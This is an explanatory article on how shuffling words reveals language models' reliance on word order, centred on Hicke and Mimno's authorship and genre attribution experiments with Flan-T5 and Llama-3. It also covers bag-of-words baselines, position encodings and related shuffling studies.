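# What shuffled text shows about word order and style in large language models

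## Word order, word counts and how a language model reads text

Shuffling a text means putting all its words in random order. A classifier that only counts words gives the same answer before and after shuffling, but a large language model often does not. Researchers use this difference to infer what the model has learned. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) used shuffling to study literary style. They trained a language model to name the author or genre of short passages from novels, and its performance fell below that of a word-counting classifier when they shuffled the passages. They concluded that the model's representation of style (the pattern in its internal values that carries information about style) relies strongly on word order.

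Shuffling the words of "the dog bit the man" may produce "bit man the the dog", which is not English, or "the man bit the dog", which is grammatical but describes a different event. Because "the" appears twice, the five words have 60 distinguishable orders, and a random shuffle is equally likely to produce any of them, including the original. Every version contains "the" twice and "dog", "bit" and "man" once each, so a reader can still tell that the text concerns a dog, a man and a bite. Shuffling destroys the grammar and the information about who bit whom and which words were next to each other.

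### Counting words

A bag of words records which words occur in a text and how often, but not their order. Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, state this assumption formally as exchangeability, which means that a bag-of-words model assigns a text the same probability under every permutation of its words. In practice, one works only from a table of word counts, with a row for each document and a column for each word in the vocabulary.

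Hicke and Mimno used two classifiers of this kind as baselines, meaning simple methods against which to compare the language models. One of them combines a weighting scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency) with a linear support vector machine, or SVM. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. A common version is

weight of word t in document d = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

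idf(t) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

where tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, n is the number of documents, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. The two added ones inside the logarithm, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfTransformer* (the manual page of a widely used Python tool), have the effect of one extra document containing every word once, which prevents division by zero. A last step divides each document's weights by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that long and short texts are comparable.

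The calculation uses three sentences: A, "the dog bit the man"; B, "the man bit the dog"; and C, "the cat slept". The word "the" occurs in all three, so its idf is ln(4/4) + 1 = 1. "Dog" occurs in two, which gives ln(4/3) + 1, or about 1.288, and "cat" in only one, which gives ln(4/2) + 1, or about 1.693. Before normalization, sentence A has a weight of 2 for "the", which occurs twice, and about 1.288 for each of its other words. Dividing each weight by the square root of the sum of their squares, about 2.996, gives the column for A.

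| Word | idf | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.385 |
| dog | 1.288 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 |
| bit | 1.288 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 |
| man | 1.288 | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 |
| cat | 1.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.652 |
| slept | 1.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.652 |

The SVM learns one coefficient w for each word. It scores a text by multiplying each word's TF-IDF weight by its coefficient, adding up the products and adding a constant b. For sentence A the score is 0.668 w(the) + 0.430 (w(dog) + w(bit) + w(man)) + b. The sign of the score determines which of two authors the SVM picks. Geometrically, the SVM divides the space of texts with a flat boundary, and training looks for the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest texts on either side. With many authors, it is common to train one scorer per author and choose the author with the highest score. The approach has long been used in authorship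 attribution, the task of deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. Jeong and Rockova trace it back to a 1998 study that separated Hamilton from Madison in the Federalist Papers with a flat boundary over 70 function words, the small grammatical words such as "of" and "upon".

Cosine delta, the other baseline, comes from literary scholarship. It is a variant of the Delta method that Burrows published in 2002, which *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) still treats as standard, alongside SVMs. The method builds a profile of each candidate's use of frequent words and picks the candidate whose profile lies closest to the disputed text. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, set out the formulas. Each word's relative frequency p becomes a standardised score

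z = (p − μ) / σ

where μ is the word's average frequency across the corpus and σ its standard deviation. If "she" makes up 1.2% of a text, and the corpus has an average of 0.8% with a standard deviation of 0.2%, then z is +2. Burrows's original Delta averages the absolute differences between two texts' z-scores. Cosine delta instead treats each list of z-scores as an arrow in a space with one dimension per word, and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between the arrows.

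The two measures can differ widely. Suppose an author's scores on two words are +1 and −0.5, and a passage has +2 and −1. The passage exaggerates the author's habits in proportion, so the arrows point the same way and cosine delta is 0, while Burrows's Delta is 0.75. Ignoring the size of the deviations seems to help. *Boosting word frequencies in authorship attribution* (2022) reports an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.908 for cosine delta, against 0.823 for Burrows's version.

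Neither baseline uses the position of a word in its formulas. Sentences A and B have the same word counts, so they get the same TF-IDF weights and z-scores, and therefore the same SVM score and the same angle to every author's profile. In the example on scikit-learn's manual page, "is this the first document" gets the same row of counts as "this is the first document".

Shuffling could change the word counts if punctuation kept a program from finding the same words in the shuffled text as in the original. Hicke and Mimno split each sentence at its spaces before shuffling, so a comma or closing quotation mark stays attached to its word. The default settings of scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.TfidfVectorizer* convert everything to lower case and skip punctuation, so the counts are the same for both versions. A single-word SVM with those settings therefore has exactly the same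 accuracy on shuffled test passages as on intact ones. This follows from the identical counts and doesn't show that the SVM is more robust than the language model.

(The equality holds for counts of single words only. Delta methods and SVMs can also count pairs of neighbouring words, and then order leaks back in, though less than one might think. A and B share the pairs "the dog", "bit the" and "the man", and differ only in that A has "dog bit" where B has "man bit".)

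### Tokens, embeddings and layers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", a good model assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". The model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it stores an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, learned in training. The embedding of "dog" is the same wherever the word occurs, so at this stage it doesn't show whether the dog bites or is bitten.

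Most large language models use the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer passes the token vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately, with the same formula at every position. Only self-attention moves information between tokens, so word order can make a difference only through that step or through the vectors that the layer receives.

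### Why self-attention alone ignores order

Inside a self-attention layer the calculation for a token i runs as follows.

1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices. The results are a query q, a key k and a value v for that token.
2. For every token j, the layer computes a score s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. A high score means that j's key matches i's query well.
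3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, m)), with the sum running over all tokens m.
4. The new vector for i is the weighted sum of the values, y(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j), with the sum running over all tokens j.

The letters i and j are only labels here. If the weights at "bit" in "dog bit man" are 0.5 for "dog", 0.2 for "bit" and 0.3 for "man", the new vector for "bit" is 0.5 v(dog) + 0.2 v(bit) + 0.3 v(man). In "man bit dog", every query, key and value is the same, so the weights are the same and the new vector is 0.3 v(man) + 0.2 v(bit) + 0.5 v(dog). The two vectors are identical because addition does not depend on order.

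Adding more layers does not help. If the first layer outputs the same vectors as before in a different order, the second layer is in the same situation as the first, and so on up the stack. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves the general statement by this induction. The property is called permutation equivariance, which means that reordering the tokens and then running the network gives the same result as running the network and then reordering its outputs. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) says that the transformer then treats a sequence as a multiset, a set in which repeated members count. The two copies of "the" in "the dog bit the man" would have the same vector at every layer.

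A classifier that averaged the final vectors of such a network would, like the SVM, give the same output however the words were shuffled. It would be more flexible than a linear SVM, which adds up contributions word by word, because attention can respond to "dog" and "bit" occurring together. But it couldn't use sequence-level information, which is whatever can be learned from the arrangement of the words but not from their counts.

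### How order gets in

Real transformers have position encodings to fix this. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. Its entries come in pairs, sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)) and cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d)), where pos is the place, i numbers the pairs, and d is the length of the vector; the waves get slower as i grows. "Dog" in second place now enters the network with different numbers from "dog" in fifth place, and its query, key and value differ accordingly. (They also tried learning the position vectors from data, with nearly identical results.)

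Many later models instead encode the distance between two tokens. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) gave an efficient method for this. *StableMask* (2024) sorts relative encodings into additive ones, such as that of Google's T5 models, and multiplicative ones. An additive encoding adds to the score s(i, j) a number that depends on how far apart i and j are. The main multiplicative encoding is RoPE (rotary position embedding), which Han and Ji (2025) call the de facto mainstream choice in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*. RoPE splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score depends on the angle between a query arrow and a key arrow, which changes with the distance i − j. The words "dog" and "bit" therefore get a different score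 in "the dog bit the man", where "dog" is one place before "bit", than in "the man bit the dog", where it is two places after.

A causal mask also gives a model information about word order. Jurafsky and Martin call models that predict text from left to right causal, and these are the most common kind today. A causal model must not use later words to predict earlier ones, so its attention layers apply a mask that sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. At "bit", the model can therefore use "the dog" in "the dog bit the man" and "the man" in "the man bit the dog".

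Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, works through a small case that shows how much order the mask supplies by itself. With words filled in, the case compares "dog bit man" with "bit dog man" in a model without position encodings.

- After one layer, the vector for "man" comes from all three words in both versions, so it is identical. *Position Coupling* (2024) states this as a general result: a one-layer decoder without position encodings predicts the same next token for any reordering that leaves the last token in place.
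- The vectors for the earlier words do differ after that first layer. In "dog bit man", the vector for "dog" comes from "dog" alone and the one for "bit" from both words. In "bit dog man" it is the other way round.
- The second layer combines these differing vectors, so "man" now gets a different result in the two versions.

A stack of two or more masked layers can therefore distinguish token orders without any position encoding, although each layer alone is close to a set operation. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) locates the position information in the similarity between token vectors. Under a causal mask, neighbouring tokens average over nearly the same predecessors, so their vectors are similar. The paper measures how often the nearer of two tokens to a given token has the more similar vector. The proportion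 was around 0.5, or chance, for the raw embeddings and mostly above 0.8 after one attention layer, even in networks with random, untrained weights.

Trained models make good use of this. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without position encodings. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was nearly the same at 13.10 without encodings and 13.05 with learned position vectors. A model without a mask, which had to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, did far worse without encodings, with a perplexity of 147.18 against 4.06 with them. The mask still contributes position information when a causal model has RoPE. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measures this contribution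 by removing the mask from trained models and checking how much position information disappears. Removing the position encodings from a causal model would therefore not turn it into a bag of words, whereas shuffling its input removes the original order, whether the model would have got it from the encodings or the mask.

### Encoders, decoders, and three terms from training

An encoder is a transformer without a causal mask, so each token can draw on the words to both sides. The usual example is BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks. A decoder has the mask and generates text one token at a time. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the input, and the decoder generates the output while also attending to the encoder's vectors. Hicke and Mimno worked with Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder from the T5 family, and Llama-3, a decoder-only model from Meta. Flan-T5's encoder gets information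 about word order only from the additive distance terms, and without them it would produce the same set of vectors for any shuffle of a passage. Llama-3 gets it from both the mask and its position encoding.

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict next or missing tokens across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Hicke and Mimno used passages paired with the author's name or the genre, which the model learned to give as its answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values to test whether they can read some property from those values. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged.

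Haviv and colleagues trained a probe to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, using the values inside their causal model without position encodings. At the first layer the probe did no better than guessing, but by the middle of the network it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned position vectors. Position can therefore be read from those values, but a model can carry information that doesn't affect its output, so they also shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen word. The average loss in predicting that word rose from about 4 to about 11, so the predictions did depend on order.

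How much language models depend on word order varies with the task and the severity of the shuffle. When Han and Ji moved 5% of the tokens by at most five places, a model's accuracy at answering questions about documents fell from 42.53% to 42.34%. It was still 37.39% when they moved half of the tokens. However, moves that short leave a word near its old neighbours, unlike a full shuffle.

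## The experiment on novels

Hicke and Mimno moved words much further than Han and Ji did, because they shuffled the words across whole sentences. The shuffling test takes up only a few sentences of their article, which appeared in *Computational Humanities Research* in June 2025. Much of the rest concerns whether a single sentence from a novel contains enough evidence of style for any classifier to work with. The details of that work affect how much can be concluded from the shuffling result.

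### The passages

For authorship, Hicke and Mimno started from 100 English novels by 33 authors, which a computational stylistics research group had compiled. They removed chapter headings, footnotes and front matter by hand, split the text into sentences and kept only those of 20 to 50 words. They kept an author only if all three of the author's novels had at least 675 such sentences. This left 81 novels by 27 authors, from Dickens's *Oliver Twist* (1839) to Woolf's *The Years* (1937). Each passage is a single sentence, far less text than traditional attribution methods usually use.

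They built the genre set themselves, with 30 novels by 30 authors in fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. For each genre they went down the list of most-downloaded books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They took a book if readers on the website Goodreads had put that genre among its top two labels and none of the other four genres there. (The article describes this selection as stopping at five books per genre. The appendix lists six, and only six fits the other numbers, since withholding one book per genre leaves 25 for training.)

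They withheld one novel per author and one per genre from training. Of Kipling's three books, for example, they withheld *Captains Courageous*. They sampled separate sentences from each of the other novels for training, validation (choosing between versions of a model) and testing. Multiplying their numbers per novel by the number of novels gives the following totals.

| | Authors | Genres |
|---|---|---|
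| Classes to choose from | 27 | 5 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 3.7% | 20% |
| Novels used in training | 54 | 25 |
| Withheld novels | 27 | 5 |
| Training passages | 29,160 | 8,000 |
| Validation passages | 1,836 | 500 |
| Test passages from novels used in training | 5,454 | 1,500 |
| Test passages from withheld novels | 2,727 | 300 |

The experiment withholds some novels because a classifier can identify an author without learning anything about the author's style. A model trained on 540 sentences of *Oliver Twist* labelled "Charles Dickens" may learn to associate the name Sowerberry with Dickens. This would help with other sentences from *Oliver Twist* but not with *Bleak House*. Success on a withheld novel has to come from something the author's books share, or from what the model learned before fine-tuning.

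The genre set is much weaker than the other. All the evidence about genre in unfamiliar books comes from five novels, including Haggard's *She* for fantasy and Le Fanu's *Carmilla* for horror, so one unusual book could change the result a lot. The novels also range from 1726 to 2003, so a classifier may partly be recognising periods. Hicke and Mimno acknowledge this but don't regard it as a flaw, because genres were more popular at some times than at others. Some of the books, including *Les Misérables* and *War and Peace*, are translations, so their words and word order are partly the translator's.

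### Fine-tuning and accuracy on intact text

Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned four sizes of Flan-T5, with 60 million, 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest is Flan-T5 XL. They also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 in a quantised form that stores each parameter in 4 bits.

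For Llama-3, each training example consisted of the passage, then the label "AUTHOR", then the author's name. For Flan-T5, the label and a gap came before the passage, and the model learned to fill the gap with the name. Each model went through the intact training passages ten times.

Every method beat random guessing on both tasks, including the two that only count words. This is notable for the SVM, because a 24-word sentence gives it only about 20 non-zero entries in a table with thousands of columns. The larger language models did better still. Accuracy rose with model size, though with diminishing returns, and Llama-3 was the most accurate on both tasks. It and Flan-T5 XL identified the right author for over half of the test passages and the right genre for over 70%.

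These overall figures combine novels that the models had partly seen with novels that they hadn't, and every method did worse on the unseen ones. For the unseen novels, Hicke and Mimno report that the two largest models scored about 6.5 times chance for authors and 2.5 times chance for genre. With 27 authors and five genres, those scores are roughly 24% and 50%.

Accuracy was much higher on familiar novels than on unfamiliar ones. The fine-tuned Llama-3 named the right author for 5,021 of the 8,181 test passages, or 61%. If its accuracy was about 24% on the withheld novels, it must have been about 80% on the others. Much of what it had learned about an author was therefore about particular books. Hicke and Mimno also conclude that the evidence each method used was partly specific to the novel.

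The shuffling test used only withheld novels, which is the right choice for a study of style. But this meant that the models' accuracy on authors started at about 24%, not 61%, and could drop only about 20 points before reaching the 3.7% expected from random guessing.

### Whether the models already knew the novels

All of these novels are famous or old enough to be freely available online, so a language model's pre-training data may include them. A model might recognise a sentence from *Bleak House* simply because it memorised the novel in pre-training, even if the novel was withheld from fine-tuning.

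To check this, Hicke and Mimno asked Llama-3 and Flan-T5 XL, without fine-tuning, to name the author of every test passage. The prompt told the model that it had seen the passage in training, gave one example from Jane Austen and one from Louisa May Alcott, and required a guess. They reasoned that a model could succeed only by having memorised the text or by matching the passage to a profile of the author's style. They considered it unlikely that the models had stylistic profiles of all these authors before fine-tuning, so they took a high score as a sign of memorisation.

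Llama-3 named the right author for 33.11% of the passages in the authorship set and 42.06% of those in the genre set. Flan-T5 XL got one passage right in the authorship set, which is 0.01%, and four in the genre set. The failure of Flan-T5 XL was probably not due to trouble with this sort of prompt. When a similar prompt asked for the genre and listed the five options, it was right 44.39% of the time, against 20% for guessing. (Llama-3 scored 56.89%.)

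Llama-3 tended to be more accurate on passages by famous authors. Its accuracy on each author correlated with the length of the author's Wikipedia page (0.65). It got 88.45% of the Dickens passages right but only 1.3% of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling novelist of the 1890s whom few people read today.

After fine-tuning, accuracy on Corelli rose to 62.05%, while accuracy on Dickens fell by half, to 44.22%. The fine-tuned model recognised 134 Dickens passages, all but one of which the original model had also recognised. The change is hard to explain, but Hicke and Mimno suggest that fine-tuning may have overwritten some of what Llama-3 had memorised and used the capacity for authors it knew less well.

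Their counts also make it possible to compare passages that the original Llama-3 could attribute with those that it couldn't.

| Original Llama-3's answer | Passages | Fine-tuned Llama-3 right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | about 2,709 | 2,177 | 80% |
| Wrong | about 5,472 | 2,844 | 52% |

The fine-tuned model did much better on passages whose author it could name before fine-tuning, but it also got half of the others right, so memorisation can't fully explain the results even for Llama-3. The table also doesn't prove that memorisation caused the difference, because some passages may be easier for both versions of the model.

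The check doesn't exclude two other ways to get the right answer. A model could identify Conan Doyle from a mention of Sherlock Holmes without remembering the sentence or knowing Conan Doyle's style. A model that has to guess might also answer "Charles Dickens" for anything that sounds Victorian, which would give it a very high score on Dickens. That can't explain the 33% overall, since answering "Dickens" every time would score 3.7%, but it could explain part of the 88%. Hicke and Mimno don't report how often Llama-3 named Dickens when the author was somebody else, which would help show whether this happened.

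Memorisation matters here because shuffling would disrupt it too. A language model learns a text by learning to predict each token from the tokens around it, so whatever it has memorised of *Bleak House* is largely words in sequence. If Llama-3 attributes a sentence to Dickens because it has memorised the sentence, shuffling the words may prevent that attribution. Its accuracy would then fall for a reason unrelated to how it represents Dickens's style.

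Flan-T5 XL is therefore the better model to look at. It showed almost no sign of having memorised the novels, and an author's fame made no significant difference to its accuracy after fine-tuning. Hicke and Mimno infer that it learned about the authors' styles during fine-tuning, whereas Llama-3 could also draw on what it had memorised. The evidence for genre is less clear, since both models could often name the genre before any fine-tuning. On withheld novels, fine-tuning improved Flan-T5 XL's accuracy for genre by 14% and Llama-3's by only 3.67%.

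### Altering the test passages

After fine-tuning the models on unaltered passages, Hicke and Mimno altered the test passages in several ways and ran the same models on each version. In this kind of test, called an ablation, researchers remove something from the input and measure how much worse the model does without it.

The paper's example is a 24-word sentence from *Oliver Twist*, in which Mrs. Sowerberry takes Oliver upstairs with a lamp and tells him that his bed is under the counter. The table shows how each version begins. STOP and NAME stand for the markers that replaced stop words and proper nouns.

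| Alteration | Beginning of the passage |
|---|---|
| None | "Then come with me," said Mrs. Sowerberry: taking up |
| No capitals | "then come with me," said mrs. sowerberry: taking up |
| No punctuation | Then come with me said Mrs Sowerberry taking up |
| Proper nouns masked | "Then come with me," said Mrs. NAME: taking up |
| Stop words masked | "STOP come STOP STOP," said Mrs. Sowerberry: taking STOP |
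| Words shuffled | way said up dirty the dim Sowerberry: bed's leading |
| All of these at once | taking upstairs STOP STOP STOP leading come lamp way |

The alterations remove very different amounts of text. Masking proper nouns removes one word from this sentence. Masking stop words removes 11 of the 24, plus the "s" of "bed's", because the standard stop-word list includes fragments of contractions. Shuffling removes no words. Removing punctuation has the small side effect of turning "bed's" into "beds", a different word.

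Removing either capitals or punctuation slightly lowered the language models' accuracy at identifying authors. It hardly affected their accuracy at identifying genre, and sometimes improved it. Hicke and Mimno find this intuitive because a novelist may have a habit of using semicolons, but horror writers as a group have no reason to share one.

Masking proper nouns reduced Llama-3's performance by 9.28% on average and Flan-T5 XL's by 4.02%. Hicke and Mimno describe the effect as relatively small and attribute this to the test passages, which came from withheld novels. Characters' names usually belong to a single book, so names learned from the training novels help little with a new one. The larger drop for Llama-3 fits the idea that it sometimes recognised books from its pre-training data, though Hicke and Mimno don't draw this connection.

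Masking stop words and shuffling hurt the language models' performance the most, and the effects were clearer in the larger models. When Hicke and Mimno shuffled the passages, Flan-T5 XL's accuracy dropped below the SVM's for both authors and genre. They show the accuracies in a bar chart but don't give a figure for the size of the drop. They say that word order was especially important for Flan-T5 XL, and they don't report a similar drop below the SVM for Llama-3.

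Flan-T5 XL beat the SVM on intact text but lost to it on shuffled text, where the SVM's accuracy was unchanged because it only counts words. So without word order, Flan-T5 XL makes worse use of the words than a far simpler program does. Either it never learned to use word counts by themselves, or the strange input prevents it from using what it learned.

### The control for stop words

Masking stop words made the models much less accurate, but it removed nearly half of a sentence, and losing that much text would probably lower accuracy whichever words were masked. Since the work on the Federalist Papers in the 1960s, researchers have treated common function words as the best evidence of authorship. The drop in accuracy fits that view but doesn't confirm it on its own.

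Hicke and Mimno therefore ran a control on Llama-3 and Flan-T5 XL. For each passage, they counted the stop words and masked the same number of words at random. In the Sowerberry sentence, this would hide around 12 words, about half of them content words such as "lamp" and "dirty". On withheld novels, accuracy was lower than when they masked only stop words, by about 8% for Llama-3 and 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL. The difference for Flan-T5 XL is too small to mean much. They conclude that stop words contribute to recognizing style, but that language models rely at least as much on less frequent words.

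They also masked one kind of stop word at a time, in nine groups such as pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions. For authorship, the number of masked words predicted the accuracy almost completely, with correlations stronger than −0.9 in both models. It mattered little which group the words came from. (The groups overlap heavily. "Down" counts as an adjective, an adverb, a noun, a preposition and a verb, so the comparison between groups is a rough one.)

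For genre in withheld novels, the number of masked words was not a significant predictor, and some word groups seemed to have an effect of their own. Pronouns mattered more than expected for Flan-T5 XL but less than expected for Llama-3, for which conjunctions had an unexpectedly large effect. Across both tasks, pronouns were the most influential group for Flan-T5 XL. They were also the most influential for the SVM, which does not use their position in the sentence. At least part of the stylistic information in pronouns therefore comes from how often a writer uses them. Shuffling keeps every pronoun in the passage, yet Flan-T5 XL still performed worse than the SVM on shuffled text.

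The control changed how Hicke and Mimno interpreted the stop-word result. Without it, they might have reported that function words are the key to style in language models. They ran no comparable control for shuffling. Such a control would disturb the text as much as a shuffle does but preserve the author's characteristic word order, though it isn't obvious how to construct one. Without it, the shuffling result could reflect the loss of that word order or just the disturbance to the text, an ambiguity the stop-word result also had before its control.

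### What Hicke and Mimno conclude

Hicke and Mimno write that the drop below the SVM demonstrates how heavily the models, especially the larger ones, rely on sequence-level information and "how strongly their representations of style rely on word ...". In the introduction, they call word order very important for identifying style in both tasks (the preprint had "extremely important"). They take this to imply that language models find information in the sequence that the words alone do not carry.

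The claim about reliance is close to what Hicke and Mimno measured, since models that had learned from intact sentences did much worse on scrambled ones. The claim about representations goes further, because it concerns the inside of the model, and accuracy measures only its answers. Hicke and Mimno did examine Flan-T5 XL's attention and word embeddings, but on text in its normal order. The claim that the sequence contains information about style beyond the word counts also gets some support from the intact passages, where the large models beat both word-counting methods. That support is limited, because a large language model differs from an SVM in many ways besides its access to word order. For instance, it has already learned which words have similar meanings, while the SVM has to learn everything from the training passages.

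Several features of the experiment limit how far the result extends.

- They fine-tuned each model once. The error bars come from resampling the results of that single run, so they don't show how much accuracy would vary if they repeated the training. For genre even the sampling error is considerable: with 300 passages and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is almost 3 percentage points.
- The authorship set consists of English novels from about a century, in passages of one sentence. Longer passages would give both the word counters and the language models more to work with, and perhaps not to the same extent. In a language with freer word order than English, shuffling might do less harm.
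- The two model families are old by now. Flan-T5 dates from 2022 and Llama-3 from 2024, and the largest model in the experiment has 8 billion parameters.
- No model trained on shuffled passages, so the experiment can't separate the loss of information about style from the effect of meeting an unfamiliar kind of text.

### Newer and larger models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of this shuffling test on newer or larger models. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of what a repeat might find, although neither tests how shuffling affects style recognition.

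*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether a model could still get the final answer to a problem from step-by-step working that had been scrambled in various ways. Language models had written the working for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. With the words in random order, accuracy was between 62.21% and 89.67%. When the researchers instead replaced each word with a random one, drawn according to how often words occurred in the original, accuracy was at most 2.67%. A 32-billion-parameter model with only pre-training was about as robust to shuffling as the version with further training.

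A language model can evidently sometimes succeed even when the words of its input are shuffled. But this task is much easier than identifying an author. If the working contains the answer, so does the shuffled text, and the model only has to pick out the right number. The result makes it harder to argue that a modern model simply can't read shuffled text, but it doesn't show whether the model could still tell Dickens from Gissing.

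The other study is about authorship and doesn't involve shuffling. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single text and asked who wrote it, without fine-tuning them or providing a list of candidates or web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. These reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorised who wrote them.

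This undermines an assumption behind the memorisation check on novels. Hicke and Mimno treated a correct answer from a model without fine-tuning as a sign that it had memorised the text, because they thought such a model was unlikely to have a profile of each author. That may well be right for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, but it is clearly wrong for Fable 5.2, which can recognise an author in a text it has never seen. With a model like this, the check would not distinguish memory of a text from knowledge of an author. Repeating the experiment with such a model would require new or private texts, as in the study by Desai and colleagues.

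The newer models' accuracy depends on familiarity with the author as much as Llama-3's did. Desai and colleagues asked the models to rate their familiarity with each person from the name alone. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 76% of the reviews by people it gave the top rating and none of those by people it gave the lowest. It also did better on longer texts. Among 206 recent stories and excerpts from novels, it named the author of 13.8% of those under 500 words and 43.3% of those over 4,000. No passage in the experiment on novels had more than 50 words, so if it were repeated on the newer models without fine-tuning or a list of candidates, their accuracy might start too low for shuffling to reduce it much.

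It is unclear how much of this success comes from style. A reviewer's subject and choice of references can also identify them, and Fable 5.2's explanations included such evidence more often when its answer was right. As a defence, Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. On a separate set of private reviews, this lowered the accuracy of the two models they tested from about 41% to 15%. Rewriting changes both the choice of words and their arrangement, so the fall can't be attributed to either.

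One of their examples suggests what a shuffling test on such a model could look like. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new short story to Joyce Carol Oates, with a stated confidence of 93%. Its reasons included sentence fragments that lack a subject and sentences that begin with "For". Shuffling would destroy both features and leave the vocabulary intact. A model's account of its reasons is poor evidence of what produced the answer, but this one yields a prediction. If the explanation is accurate, Fable 5.2 should be much less confident about Oates when given the same words in random order.

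## Three shuffling tests and the question each answers

Hicke and Mimno shuffled only the test passages, but researchers can also shuffle the fine-tuning or pre-training text. The choice can make a large difference to scores. On one common task, the same language model scored 68% on shuffled text after fine-tuning on intact text and 80% after fine-tuning on shuffled text.

| Where the shuffling happens | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Test | Question it answers |
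|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | intact | intact | shuffled | How much does this trained model depend on word order? |
| Fine-tuning and test | intact | shuffled | shuffled | How well can the model learn the task from the words alone? |
| Pre-training | shuffled | intact | intact | Does the model need normal word order before fine-tuning? |

### Reliance on order and order information

Two quantities are easy to confuse here. In the formulas below, Acc is accuracy on the test set and "trained" refers to fine-tuning.

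reliance on order = Acc(trained intact, tested intact) − Acc(trained intact, tested shuffled)

order information = Acc(trained intact, tested intact) − Acc(trained shuffled, tested shuffled)

Order information measures how much worse a model does if it never has the word order and can adapt to not having it. This makes it closer to a property of the task, whereas reliance is a property of one trained model.

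An invented example shows how much reliance on order and order information can differ. Suppose one copy of a language model is trained on intact passages and then names the right author for 55% of intact test passages but only 25% of shuffled ones. A second copy, trained on shuffled passages, gets 45% of the shuffled test passages right. An SVM that uses word counts gets 35% on either version. Reliance on order is 55 − 25 = 30 points, while order information is only 55 − 45 = 10 points. On shuffled passages, the first copy scores 10 points below the SVM, but this doesn't show that the language model needs word order to recognise authors, because the second copy scores 10 points above the SVM without it. Most of the information the model needs is in the words themselves, and the first copy never learned to use them when they were shuffled.

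The remaining 20 points are the cost of distribution shift, meaning a difference between the texts a model learned from and those in the test. In general,

reliance on order = order information + cost of distribution shift

where the last term is Acc(trained shuffled, tested shuffled) − Acc(trained intact, tested shuffled).

Suppose instead that the second copy scores only 30%. Order information then accounts for 25 points, and the language model scores below the SVM even after training on shuffled text. The first copy still scores 55% and 25%, so an experiment that shuffles only the test text can't distinguish the two situations.

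Reliance can still set an upper limit on order information, because practice on shuffled text should not normally make a model worse at shuffled text. A small drop without retraining is therefore more informative than a large one. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, a 32-billion-parameter model got 78.67% of its answers right from working whose lines were shuffled, and 78.33% when all the words were shuffled. This shows, without retraining, that the order of words within a line hardly mattered for that task. A large drop, such as Flan-T5 XL's on the novels, could be mostly order information or mostly distribution shift.

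### Fine-tuning on shuffled text

In 2021, several groups shuffled the input of BERT and its relatives, mostly on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, shuffled the text in both fine-tuning and testing. They gave the training sentences a new random order on every pass, so the model couldn't get used to one particular scramble. (They also removed capitals and punctuation, so their figures include the effect of losing those.)

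On MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 79.8%. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it fell from 89.1% to 87.5%. The drop was much larger on CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. CoLA scores measure correlation with human judgements, where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, and BERT's fell from 50.7 to 14.3. This is reassuring, because a shuffling test that showed no effect on judging grammar would be suspect.

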